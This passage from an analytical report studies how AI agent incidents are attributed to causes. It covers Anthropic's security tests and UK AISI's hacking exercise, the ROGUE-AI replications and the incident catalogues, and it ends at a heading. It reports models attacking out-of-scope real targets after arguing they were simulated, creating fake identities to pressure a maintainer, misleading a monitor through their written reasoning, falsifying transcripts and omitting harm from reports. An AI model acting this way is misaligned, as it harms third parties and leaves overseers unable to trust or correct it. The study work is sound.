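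More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, which is unsurprising since the model already believed it. Evidence about permission made a large difference, which supports the flawed specification label because the prompt had not said what the model could attack. However, the operator's note arrived after the model had found the company, and a general limit written beforehand might have worked less well. The model also has some responsibility for not asking, since its reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of replays.

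### A model that could not give up

In one of the three incidents, the research model recognised a real company's name and stopped. In July, Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that newer models behaved better. But when the researchers replayed up to ten actions from that moment, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays.

The model might still have stopped the attack later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 68% chance of stopping within 200. But if something earlier in the session kept causing it to continue, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

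Anthropic got better results with a much simpler change. It added an instruction that the model could use a command to end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. The model used the command in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. It did so within ten turns in 40% of replays that started from the later point where it debated whether the internet was real.

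The Opus 4.6 incident shows that the command also has to work. The model recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to give up, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness blocked it. The model tried seven more times during the session. This fault was in Anthropic's own software and was separate from the open network in Irregular's environment.

### Replacing the model

Anthropic also gave eight other Claude models the Mythos 5 session up to action 67 and let each take one turn. The eight models held back about 53% to 100% of the time, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5. Flawed learned generalisation clearly passes the replacement test for this incident.

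The label has less support in the other two sessions. In the Opus 4.7 session, only Mythos 5.1, a newer model, held back in most replays. Opus 4.7 held back in about 17% of its replays, and the other models in 20% to 49%. In the research model's session, three of the other eight models mostly held back and five mostly went ahead, including the new Opus 5. The test suggests that the behavior in both sessions was due more to the situation than to the particular model.

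But all these models come from one developer, so the comparison would not reveal a defect they all share. Each model also took only one turn, in a session another model had started.

The best-supported labels therefore differ between incidents that Anthropic diagnosed together:

| Incident | Best-supported labels | Parties they predict |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Software fault and flawed learned generalisation | Irregular; Anthropic as model developer |
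| Opus 4.7 | Software fault and flawed specification | Irregular; Anthropic as author of the prompt |
| Research model | Software fault and flawed specification, because the prompt offered no way to give up | Irregular; Anthropic as author of the prompt |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Two software faults | Irregular; Anthropic as maker of the harness |

The last row is the least certain, because Anthropic studied that incident in less depth and did not resample it.

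### Limits of the methods and the search for a cause in training

Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in each method. A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its behaviour, and its answers vary with the wording of the questions. Edited sessions can look artificial, and a model that resumes halfway may just continue the bad behaviour already in the record. Other models graded most of the results, so differences between conditions are more reliable than absolute rates.

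Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated, the translations showed signs that it represented those surroundings as real. The translations can include invented content, and Anthropic considers this result weak.

Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, but that kind of evidence had misled it in July. Resampling deserves more weight here because it showed that Mythos 5's behaviour barely depended on the doubts the model expressed.

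The company then searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Mild forms appeared in 3.4% of early training episodes and 2.0% of late ones, so training did not seem to reward them consistently. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated. Most of these came from computer-use tasks where a flaw made the intended solution unavailable.

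The most useful clue is Anthropic's decision to remove certain exercises from Mythos 5's training. In these exercises, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version with the exercises and one without, and released the one without because employees found it more usable. It now calls the removal a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a checkpoint from midway through training and continued training it with a wider set of such exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

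So training could have reduced the problem, but at the time Anthropic had little evidence that these exercises worked and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Even when a failure is correctly labeled as the model developer's, the developer may not know what to change to prevent it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. It has published the Mythos 5 session, so outsiders can check Anthropic's interpretation of the log and give the same text to other models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and other transcripts. The initial agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended, but METR does not seem to have published any findings on the incidents by early December 2026.

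### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

A separate event is a better test of the open network's role. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access so they could download tools. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

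In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, so under a strict definition this was a near miss rather than an incident.

An accidentally open network cannot explain this behaviour, but some runs were misconfigured in another way. An error in the prompt made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. UK AISI says this error doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

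In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for UK AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run. They stopped it just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary from which the agent would continue. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. A simulator answered the agent's commands, so nothing reached the internet. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it went ahead with the attack in every sample, even with all 16.

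They then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 31%. As Anthropic also found, evidence about the target changed what the model said much more than what it did, while an explicit order usually stopped it from attacking. The two organisations shared findings as they worked, so their results are not fully independent.

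Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model inferred that an AI agent ran the project because it contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the model's answers, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. If these had been honest mistakes, some would probably have supported the opposite view.

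Finally, they built 100 simulated exercises, each of which named the in-scope target, and ran eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and the other six models ranged from 0% to 8%. This is a better replacement test than Anthropic's because it includes another developer's models and follows each model over many actions. When Mythos 5 did not try, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to register an account, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

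The comparison with newer models is less reliable. Several recent Claude models often raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test, while Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of samples. Some of the newer models' restraint may therefore come from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its sessions it correctly wrote that the tool results were fabricated.

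### Scoring the two cases

Anthropic's explanation changed between July and September, but under either one the easiest effective measure was to try loading an outside website from inside each environment before starting a test. Irregular, which built the environments, could have done this, and so could Anthropic, which ran the models. Anthropic could also have checked every route to the internet or watched the sessions as they ran, and it admits that both companies could have reviewed logs more thoroughly.

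An automated connection test is easy to justify in Judge Hand's terms. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate is approximate because the search missed some runs. If each harmful run did $1 million of damage, an invented figure, the expected loss was about $43 per run, and the test costs far less than that.

Under the July explanation, the main label is software fault, which predicts that Irregular could most easily have prevented the incidents. Irregular tied with Anthropic for the easiest preventive measure, so that label is a partial match. The label added in September, flawed learned generalisation, predicts Anthropic in its role as model developer. On its own, that label would be a miss, because the people who train Claude could not have closed Irregular's network. Anthropic also ran the tests, but the label does not refer to that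 role. The four incidents together count as one partial match.

Anthropic was able to respond well without first classifying the incidents correctly. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found signs of internet access and a week before it published any diagnosis. Its new rules for outside testers cover all three possible origins. Testers must verify that the environment is isolated, confirm that the task is solvable, and state what is in scope. They must also write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no access may be false.

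The UK AISI case is a miss. The best label is flawed learned generalisation, which again predicts Anthropic, as model developer, but UK AISI could have restricted the network and already used fine-grained controls in all its other evaluations. Adding flawed specification as a second label would raise the score to partial, since UK AISI wrote the prompt. The argument for adding it is weak, because naming the permitted target did not restrain Mythos 5 in the 100 simulated exercises. An instruction not to carry out this particular attack mostly worked, but UK AISI had no reason to write one beforehand.

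### When other layers fail

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. All four occurred in one partner's environments, and a sealed network would have prevented them. But that explanation doesn't fit UK AISI's incident, which occurred in a different environment where internet access was intended.

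Anthropic agrees that containment matters but says that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail". Many useful agents need the internet, so nobody can isolate them completely. The behaviour also occurs outside hacking exercises. In simulated software, data and infrastructure work, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its environment in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 did so in none.

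Misaligned reasoning can also disable monitoring, another layer of protection. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a model that reviews sessions afterwards, on the Mythos 5 log. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's written reasoning misled it into treating the targets as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Suppose, for illustration, that isolation fails in one environment in 1,000 and a monitor misses one attack in 20. If the failures are independent, harm gets through both layers in one case in 20,000. If the reasoning that misleads the agent always misleads the monitor too, the monitor adds no protection and harm gets through in one case in 1,000.

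Better training is therefore valuable even where closing the network is easier. But this doesn't make training a substitute for containment, since Anthropic could not find a root cause and its newer models still took severely harmful actions in about a third of the simulated hacking exercises. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) makes whoever runs the test responsible for providing an environment that prevents harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

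## What catalogues and replications show about telling causes apart

Anthropic could replay its incidents because it had the sessions and the models. Most people who want to learn from agent failures have neither, so they start from public reports or catalogues of them.

### What the catalogues record

The Agent Incident Registry, compiled by Kumar and colleagues, has 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. In 184 of them, somebody suffered harm. Most of the others are flaws, such as EchoLeak, that researchers found before anyone exploited them. In 92 records the agent failed without any adversary, and 87 of those failures did harm.

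These numbers depend heavily on which websites supplied the records. Among records of generative AI systems that acted themselves, 24% involve real harm, rising to 40% if we leave out the ten websites that supplied the most records. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against inferring any failure rate from the registry.

Each record has a causal role, which is whether the agent acted, was the target, produced output that a person acted on, or was merely made to produce a response. This role covers less than the four origins do, yet Kumar and colleagues mark even this as debatable in 113 records. They also match records to the security organisation OWASP's list of ten agent risks, and 350 of the 451 records within that list's scope match more than one risk.

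The registry has the least information about prevention. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't reveal whether any safeguard worked, so Kumar and colleagues exclude safeguard outcomes from their analysis. The field for an agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. The fields for the agent's authority and for whether anyone could reverse its action are also unusable, because too few sources describe them.

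The AI Incident Database covers AI harms of every kind and treats causes as optional. One of its taxonomies links a system's goal to its methods and to known or possible causes of failure. In an example described by Ezell and colleagues, the cause listed for a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups was "distributional bias". To prevent a repeat, an engineer would need to know more, such as whether the instructions to human raters had skewed the training. The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies its own categories of cause and risk to the same database, so it relies on the same public reports.

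METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades 44 incidents for deception and for overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task. METR included only cases in which it judged that an agent had deliberately acted against its user's intentions. That makes sense for tracking severity, but it means the origin of each incident is assumed before grading starts. The sources are also narrow, with 18 incidents from METR's own tests and 21 from Anthropic's system cards, so a company that publishes its models' misbehaviour appears more often than one that doesn't.

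*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public repositories into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents. This larger study comes from a Carnegie Mellon University team separate from the one behind ROGUE-AI. Its categories describe what a person could see, stop or undo. Replit's deletion illustrates insufficient control, PocketOS's a lack of time to intervene, and OpenClaw's a failed attempt to stop the agent. These categories are more relevant to prevention than the four origins because each suggests a missing control, but they don't identify who should have supplied it.

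Wang, Zhu and colleagues list what the two repositories leave out:

- how much the agent did on its own;
- how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm;
- whether there was an approval step;
- whether anyone could undo the result;
- who bore the harm.

Finding the cheapest preventer would also require knowing what each precaution cost and what warnings each party had received. The best evidence that Railway had been warned about its API was a forum reply posted eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, which a catalogue built from news stories would probably miss. Catalogues can also repeat errors. The Carnegie Mellon study describes Summer Yue's emails as irreversibly deleted, although the command in her screenshot moved messages to the trash.

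### How ROGUE-AI tests a reported cause

ROGUE-AI, the project that rebuilt the Replit deletion, started from the same kind of report but tested the causes. Before doing so, Wang and colleagues compared each of 253 reports with the most detailed source they could open. They confirmed 168, corrected 76, could not confirm seven, and found that two conflicted with their sources. Almost a third of the reports therefore contained some mistake, though most corrections concerned a number, a date or a model's name. One of the two conflicting reports was published under a headline that attributed the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster blamed human error after its own investigation.

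The team then kept 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose caused the harm or served the attacker. This rule excludes failures of a vendor's own infrastructure, such as the bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. ROGUE-AI therefore can't show how often people mistake such faults for failures of the model.

From this pool the team built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Each treats the report as a causal claim with five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard in that environment, the agent's action, and the harm. A matched control keeps everything except the hazard. For a given model, the effect of the hazard is

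effect = Pr(harm, with the hazard) − Pr(harm, without the hazard).

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 control sessions (0.2%), an estimated effect of 17.7 percentage points.

This subtraction is a fair estimate only if the harm is possible with the hazard present and impossible without it, and the two versions are otherwise identical. For the result to apply to the original incident, an agent doing the task in the normal way must also run into the hazard, and the builders must not add rules, pressure or hints that aren't in the report. A program, not a model, checks the files, messages and payments at the end to determine whether harm occurred.

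Across all replications, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. As in the Replit case, the low control figure results largely from the design. The main finding is the rate in sessions with the hazard, which shows that current models still make many of the reported mistakes when somebody recreates the circumstances.

The experiment can confirm that a blamed hazard was necessary for the harm in the rebuilt setting, but not that it was the right thing to blame. Suppose a report on a deleted database had named the agent's permission to delete tables as the cause. A control without that permission would also have brought the harm to zero. Any necessary condition would pass this test, so the cause it confirms depends on which one the report's author chose to mention.

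### How many incidents repeated

Wang and colleagues reproduced the reported harm in 96 of 108 replications (89%). At least one of the five main models caused harm in 57, and in 32 of these the difference from the control passed a statistical test. For the other 51, the team tried older or weaker models, which repeated 23 of the mistakes in an unchanged set-up. Another 16 recurred after the team revised the set-up within what the report allowed, for example by restoring a missing detail of the product. The 89% therefore measures whether some model can make the mistake in some version that fits the report, not whether today's models usually make it.

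The 12 cases that never repeated include EchoLeak and a cloud version of the Kiro deletion. The second result gives little support to either side of the Kiro dispute, because the press reports and Amazon's reply omit nearly everything the agent read before it acted.

Individual results are also less reliable than the totals. As a check, a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents from the same records. The overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 sessions in the new set and 11 of 33 in the original. But for 5 of the 11 incidents, the two sets disagreed on whether the failure repeated. Settling a particular case would take several independent rebuilds.

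### Harm without attackers

Of the 199 incidents, 72 did harm in ordinary use. Of these 72, 62 involved no attacker and only two were prompt injections. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products were prompt injections. Anyone who judged the danger from published demonstrations would therefore overestimate how much of the reported harm came from hostile text.

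The count shows that the adversarial label doesn't apply to most reported harm, though it is the easiest of the four to assign when the hostile text survives. We can't infer that attackers cause only a small share of all harm, because victims might never notice an attack as quiet as EchoLeak.

### What explains the differences in harm

Wang and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in harm rates each factor explains. Differences between replications account for 75%, differences between root causes for 18%, and differences between models for 2%. Every replication has a root cause, so the 18% is presumably part of the 75%.

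The root causes in ROGUE-AI differ from the four origins but serve a similar purpose, and they are a poor guide to whether a failure will recur. One of them is "wrong target", which covers actions on the wrong path, recipient or amount. GPT-5.6-luna ran a clean-up script that reached the user's home directory in all 30 sessions of one replication, but it never sent a payment in the wrong unit in the 60 sessions of another. Both mistakes count as wrong targets, so someone who knew only the label could not have predicted which one would recur.

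The 2% reflects how much the tested models differ from one another, not how much better a model could be. It therefore doesn't show that models hardly matter or that developers can do little. Suppose two models both cause harm in 90% of sessions in one set-up and 10% in another. The set-up then explains all the variation and the model none, but a third model that always stopped to ask would still prevent every one of those harms.

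The models differed widely on some replications. In the eight where an agent breaks an explicit rule from its user, the two OpenAI models caused no harm, while the other three caused harm in 23% to 30% of sessions. Wang and colleagues also ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of the replications. It caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five main models on the same set. This is limited evidence of progress, because Sonnet 5.5 was the only newer model they tested and its maker's safety filter had blocked 30 of the other replications.

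All five models did harm in 18 replications and none did in 51, so in almost two thirds of the set-ups, switching among these models would not have changed whether the failure occurred. A customer choosing a supplier in late 2026 would often gain more by removing the hazard than by switching models.

### When one session has several causes

ROGUE-AI's single-edit experiment, which also bore on the Terraform case, comes closer to the replacement test. For each of the 208 harmful sessions, it reran the model's choice at the first harmful step five times with the original text and five times after each edit. An edit counted as removing the harm if it cut the rate of harmful choices by at least half, the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, and a neutral note of the same length did not have the same effect.

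With five attempts per condition, the intervals separate only if the harm falls from all five attempts to none, so the experiment probably missed some weaker causes. Even so, at least one edit removed the harm in 118 of the 208 sessions, and in 62 of those, two or more different edits did.

| Edit that removed the harm | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Taking out the task's request for the harmful step, or the pressure to take it | 63 |
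| Adding a warning about the hazard, whether early in the session or just before the step | 53 |
| Repeating the rule in the user's message | 32 |
| Removing text by a third party who was not an attacker | 21 |
| Adding a warning early in the session, when a late one did not work | 19 |
| Removing an attacker's text | 13 |
| Adding a warning just before the step, when an early one did not work | 6 |

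The rows overlap because one session can respond to several edits. In more than half of the sessions with an identified cause, the failure depended on several things, so even a complete log and unlimited reruns would not identify a single cause.

The edits also identify remedies more clearly than origins. In 53 sessions, a warning helped wherever it appeared, and Wang and colleagues describe these as cases where the agent never saw the hazard. Perhaps the person who set the task should have mentioned it, which would make the specification flawed, or the harness should have displayed it, or a competent model would have checked for it unprompted. Similarly, if a lamp would have prevented a driver from hitting an unlit barrier, the missing lamp is a but-for cause of the crash, but an attentive driver might have stopped without it.

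The model was more at fault in some sessions. Wang and colleagues used a model to read 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had already received output that revealed the hazard, but it never named the hazard before acting. Among the 208 sessions, 42 kept ending in harm whatever the researchers edited, even when they placed a warning directly before the step. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced 37 of those 42. Flawed learned generalisation is the natural label for the 42 sessions, but justifying it took dozens of reruns per session.

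Reruns cannot directly show why a model ignored a warning. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action is not enough to show that a model knowingly worked against its developer, and that closer study of such actions has mostly found benign explanations. Anthropic's security tests are an important exception, because closer study undermined an initial benign explanation. For such cases, *Model Incrimination* proposes that investigators read the model's written reasoning for possible motives, then change the environment to test each one. Investigators cannot check their conclusions against a known record of the model's motives, so the method relies on independent experiments reaching the same result.

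### How well labellers agree

Few organisations will run hundreds of experiments on an incident, so most labels will continue to come from someone reading a report. One way to judge such labels is to ask whether two readers choose the same one. The usual measure is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Models did most of the labelling in ROGUE-AI. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash separately labelled each incident. Their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.65, on whether a decision by the agent had caused the harm, to 0.88, on the kind of adversary involved. GPT-5.6-luna settled disagreements on 134 incidents. For 22 values, all three models gave different answers, so another model applied written tie-break rules and an author made the final choice.

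Wang and colleagues then had GPT-5.6-luna relabel the 72 real-world harms without seeing the earlier labels. It agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases. That is 92%, but kappa was only 0.68, because two labellers who each answer "no attacker" for 62 of 72 incidents would agree about 76% of the time by chance. Even if all six disputed incidents had involved attackers, 56 of the 72 would still have had none, so the main finding holds.

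Root causes were less stable. The new label matched the old one in 55 of 72 incidents (kappa 0.70), so nearly a quarter changed on a second reading. The labels may be even less stable than this suggests, because the model that relabelled the incidents had also settled many of the original disagreements. An author checked 30 randomly chosen incidents and accepted every root-cause and adversary label, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%.

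People did somewhat better in the Carnegie Mellon study. Its two coders labelled 139 incidents with 12 kinds of breakdown and reached kappas of 0.74 to 0.93. They had already refined the definitions over more than sixteen rounds, and they could assign several labels to one incident. They were also labelling what happened between a user and an agent, which reports describe more often than they describe causes. The Agent Incident Registry is not comparable, because its second reviewer could see the first person's labels.

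ROGUE-AI's two labellers could agree on a label and both be wrong. They read the same short record of each incident, so if that record left out a shared database or a missing approval step, both would miss it. Models from different companies may also interpret records in similar ways, since they learn from much the same text.

### The rule that chooses the nearest cause

When several root causes fit, the labellers also had to choose the one closest to the agent's decision, a rule that decides many hard cases in advance. For example, deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the task was unclear. "Unchecked authority", which covers serious actions taken without the confirmation or limits a human process would require, applies only if no other cause fits.

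A rule like this makes labels more consistent, and it suits a project that studies agents' decisions. But it also makes labellers more likely to attribute a failure to the model than to the people who wrote the instructions or granted the access. Wang and colleagues classify the Terraform deletion at DataTalks.Club as a wrong target. That label is accurate, but it omits Alexey Grigorev's order to combine two projects against the agent's advice, which is the best-supported origin of the failure. ROGUE-AI has no root cause for a flawed specification, so the labellers could not have chosen it.

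The Replit deletion presumably belongs under "instruction disregard" in ROGUE-AI, which gives a code freeze as an example in its definition. That label suggests that the model was responsible, but the matched control tests a choice made by Replit, because it removes the shared database and leaves the freeze in place. The model's disregard of the freeze and Replit's use of a shared database can both be but-for causes, and an analyst who counted only the labels would never learn about the database.

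Labellers could choose unchecked authority only as a last resort, yet it accounts for 21 of the 72 real-world harms, just behind wrong target with 23. Any incident with both too much access and a second cause went into another category, so excess permission, which the four origins leave out, was probably a factor in more than those 21 incidents.

### Reading causes from logs

An investigator who has the log could in principle use a model to find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early test of this, a benchmark called Who&When that contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but found the decisive step in only 14.2%. The benchmark defines that step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. ROGUE-AI favours the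 cause nearest the harmful decision, so people who applied the two approaches correctly to the same log could still name different mistakes.

Models have improved greatly since then, and researchers in 2026 rely on them for this work, though with safeguards. In ROGUE-AI, models read the transcripts of the 51 replications that had not reproduced the harm and judged whether the tested model or the set-up had prevented it. The team then acted on each diagnosis by trying other models or changing the set-up, and 39 of the 51 reproduced the harm. This is encouraging, but it isn't an accuracy rate, because a replication might succeed after a change even if the diagnosis was partly wrong. Models were less dependable when reviewing newly built replications. In one test, they and the automatic checks rejected all 8 faulty builds but also 11 of 18 sound ones.

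A log can also mislead the model that reads it, as Mythos 5's written reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor. Similarly, an investigator who trusts an agent's closing report to the user will often conclude that nothing went wrong. ROGUE-AI found that Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its reports on 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49.

Automated reading is therefore most useful for finding possible causes. A model can search thousands of pages and pick out a step where the trouble may have begun, which can then be tested by a rerun with that step changed. Without the rerun, a model's confident explanation of the log has much the same weakness as the agent's own account of what it did wrong.

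### What investigators need

The evidence required depends on which origin an investigator wants to confirm or exclude, and different parties usually hold it.

| Question | Evidence needed | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Was the instruction adequate, and did the model receive it? | Everything the model read, including the system prompt and any summaries | Product maker |
| Would other competent models have acted differently? | The session up to the harmful step, and access to the original model version | Product maker and model developer |
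| Did code or settings differ from what their makers intended? | Change logs, the history of permissions, and a record of the intended design | Whoever maintains the part |
| Did somebody plant hostile text? | The emails, pages and files the agent read, in their original form | Deploying organisation or user |
| Who could have prevented the harm cheaply? | The settings available at the time, earlier warnings, and the cost of each measure | All of them |

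Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep logs for every component, including the software between the model and its tools, and share them with investigators on request. Public reports could include redacted versions. In their example, EchoLeak, public advisories establish that a hostile email led Copilot to reveal data, but not whether Copilot failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or recognised this and followed them anyway. Microsoft has not published the model's reasoning or the intermediate prompts, which might settle the question.

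METR has proposed giving outside investigators more access. Its *Updates* dates the proposal to 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to read complete transcripts, interview staff, run the same models in similar situations, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Developers could also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This applies the replacement test to training, and no outsider can do it without the developer's help. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner.

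The Hugging Face incident shows why such access matters. Several origins were present at once: some of the agents' test tasks were accidentally impossible, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate could communicate, and many joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. No attacker directed them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators report that agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although each falsification they saw was small.

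OpenAI gave the three investigators more than a thousand transcripts and let them work on its premises for six days. It also set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues say they disclosed every important redaction they know of, but that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. Their findings are still far better evidence than a company's statement alone, but their access depended on OpenAI's consent.

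Most proposals for better logging assume that the log is a faithful record, and the falsified transcripts weaken that assumption. None of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue involves an agent effectively erasing evidence from its logs. In October, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most critical security systems. The harness or the server should write the log where the agent cannot change it, so that investigators can compare it with the agent's version.

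Logs also have to be kept long enough for someone to look for them. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and let some approved customers have nothing stored. Such limits protect privacy, but incidents can stay hidden for longer than a month. Anthropic found the earliest of its security-test break-ins about half a year after it happened, in records of its own tests. Under the 30-day default, nobody could have replayed a customer's session that old.

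## How well the label predicted the party across the cases

Every case has a score, but several labels are provisional because the records are incomplete. Where the table names two parties who could have prevented the failure, the score uses the first. That party is a customer who only had to change a setting, while the second is a supplier that could have protected all its customers at once. The last column shows the score if each case keeps only the label nearest the agent's harmful decision, which is the rule ROGUE-AI's labellers followed.

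| Case | Label or labels | Predicted party | Cheapest preventer | Score | Score with the nearest label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Flawed learned generalisation | Anthropic | Lemkin, or Replit | Miss | Miss |
| PocketOS | Flawed learned generalisation | Anthropic | PocketOS, or Railway | Miss | Miss |
| Kiro | Flawed learned generalisation; software fault | Developer of Kiro's model; AWS | AWS | Partial | Miss |
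| Grok | Software fault; flawed specification | xAI | xAI | Hit | Hit |
| DataTalks.Club | Flawed specification; flawed learned generalisation | Grigorev; Anthropic | Grigorev | Partial | Miss |
| Claude bugs, 2025 | Software fault | Anthropic | Anthropic | Hit | Hit |
| Claude Code changes, 2026 | Software fault; flawed specification | Anthropic | Anthropic | Hit | Hit |
| OpenClaw | Software fault; flawed learned generalisation | OpenClaw's maintainers; the model's developer | Yue, or the maintainers | Miss | Miss |
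| EchoLeak | Adversarial compromise; software fault | Microsoft | Microsoft | Hit | Hit |
| Cline | Adversarial compromise; software fault | Cline | Cline | Hit | Hit |
| Anthropic's security tests | Software fault; flawed learned generalisation | Irregular; Anthropic as model developer | Irregular and Anthropic as test operator, tied | Partial | Miss |
| UK AISI's test | Flawed learned generalisation | Anthropic as model developer | UK AISI | Miss | Miss |

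The label correctly predicted the party that could have prevented the failure in five cases, was partly right in three, and was wrong in four. Without EchoLeak and UK AISI's test, which are not incidents in the strict sense, the counts are four, three and three.

Three of the label's correct predictions are weak evidence that it works, because xAI controlled every layer of Grok and Anthropic controlled nearly every layer in its two episodes. In the other nine cases, the label predicted the right party in two, was partly right in three and was wrong in four, which is a poor record for a guide to prevention.

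### The label that never found the preventer

Flawed learned generalisation appears in seven cases and never leads to the party that could have prevented the failure with the least effort. Those seven are the only cases that are not hits. The other three labels appear 13 times and lead to the right party 11 times. The two exceptions are both software faults. In Anthropic's security tests, Irregular and Anthropic tied for least effort, and at OpenClaw, Yue could have restricted the agent's access with less effort than the maintainers needed to change the harness.

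This result is partly due to the scoring rule. The rule ranks new training last, so a label that predicts the model developer can be correct only when nothing outside the model would have prevented the failure. Events after the incidents give the ranking some independent support. Railway and Replit had fixes running within about a week, whereas Anthropic could not find a single cause in training for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

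The scores also depend on judgement. If each case could have only one label, all three partial matches would become misses. A more generous investigator could count deliberate designs such as Replit's shared database, Railway's immediate deletions and UK AISI's open network as software faults. If the same investigator also chose the supplier as the party that could most easily have prevented the failures at Replit, PocketOS and OpenClaw, all four misses would become partial matches. The same facts can therefore produce seven misses or none, though the five hits don't change.

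### Where the harm had to pass

An origin is where a flaw arose, but who could have prevented the harm depends on who controlled a point it had to pass through. For example, if a washing machine's hose splits and floods the flat below, the flaw may have come from the hose factory, but the tenant could have prevented the flood by closing the kitchen tap that supplies the hose before going on holiday.

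A model's bad decision has to pass through the harness, a credential and the service that receives the command before it harms anyone. A company controls none of these in its role as model developer. This is why the label "flawed learned generalisation" is such a poor predictor of which party could have prevented the failure, even when the label is correct.

With a software fault, the broken part is often one of the places where the failure could have been stopped. Microsoft's link filter stood between Copilot and the attacker's server, so repairing the filter would have blocked the leak. The person who wrote a flawed instruction may also control other safeguards. Grigorev wrote the instruction to combine two projects, and he could have switched on deletion protection.

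The adversarial label does well because the scoring rule bases its prediction on control. For the other labels, the rule predicts the party where the failure originated. A compromise originates with the attacker, but the rule predicts whoever controlled the channel the attacker used. Predicting the attacker would have been wrong in both cases.

### Naming whoever granted the permission

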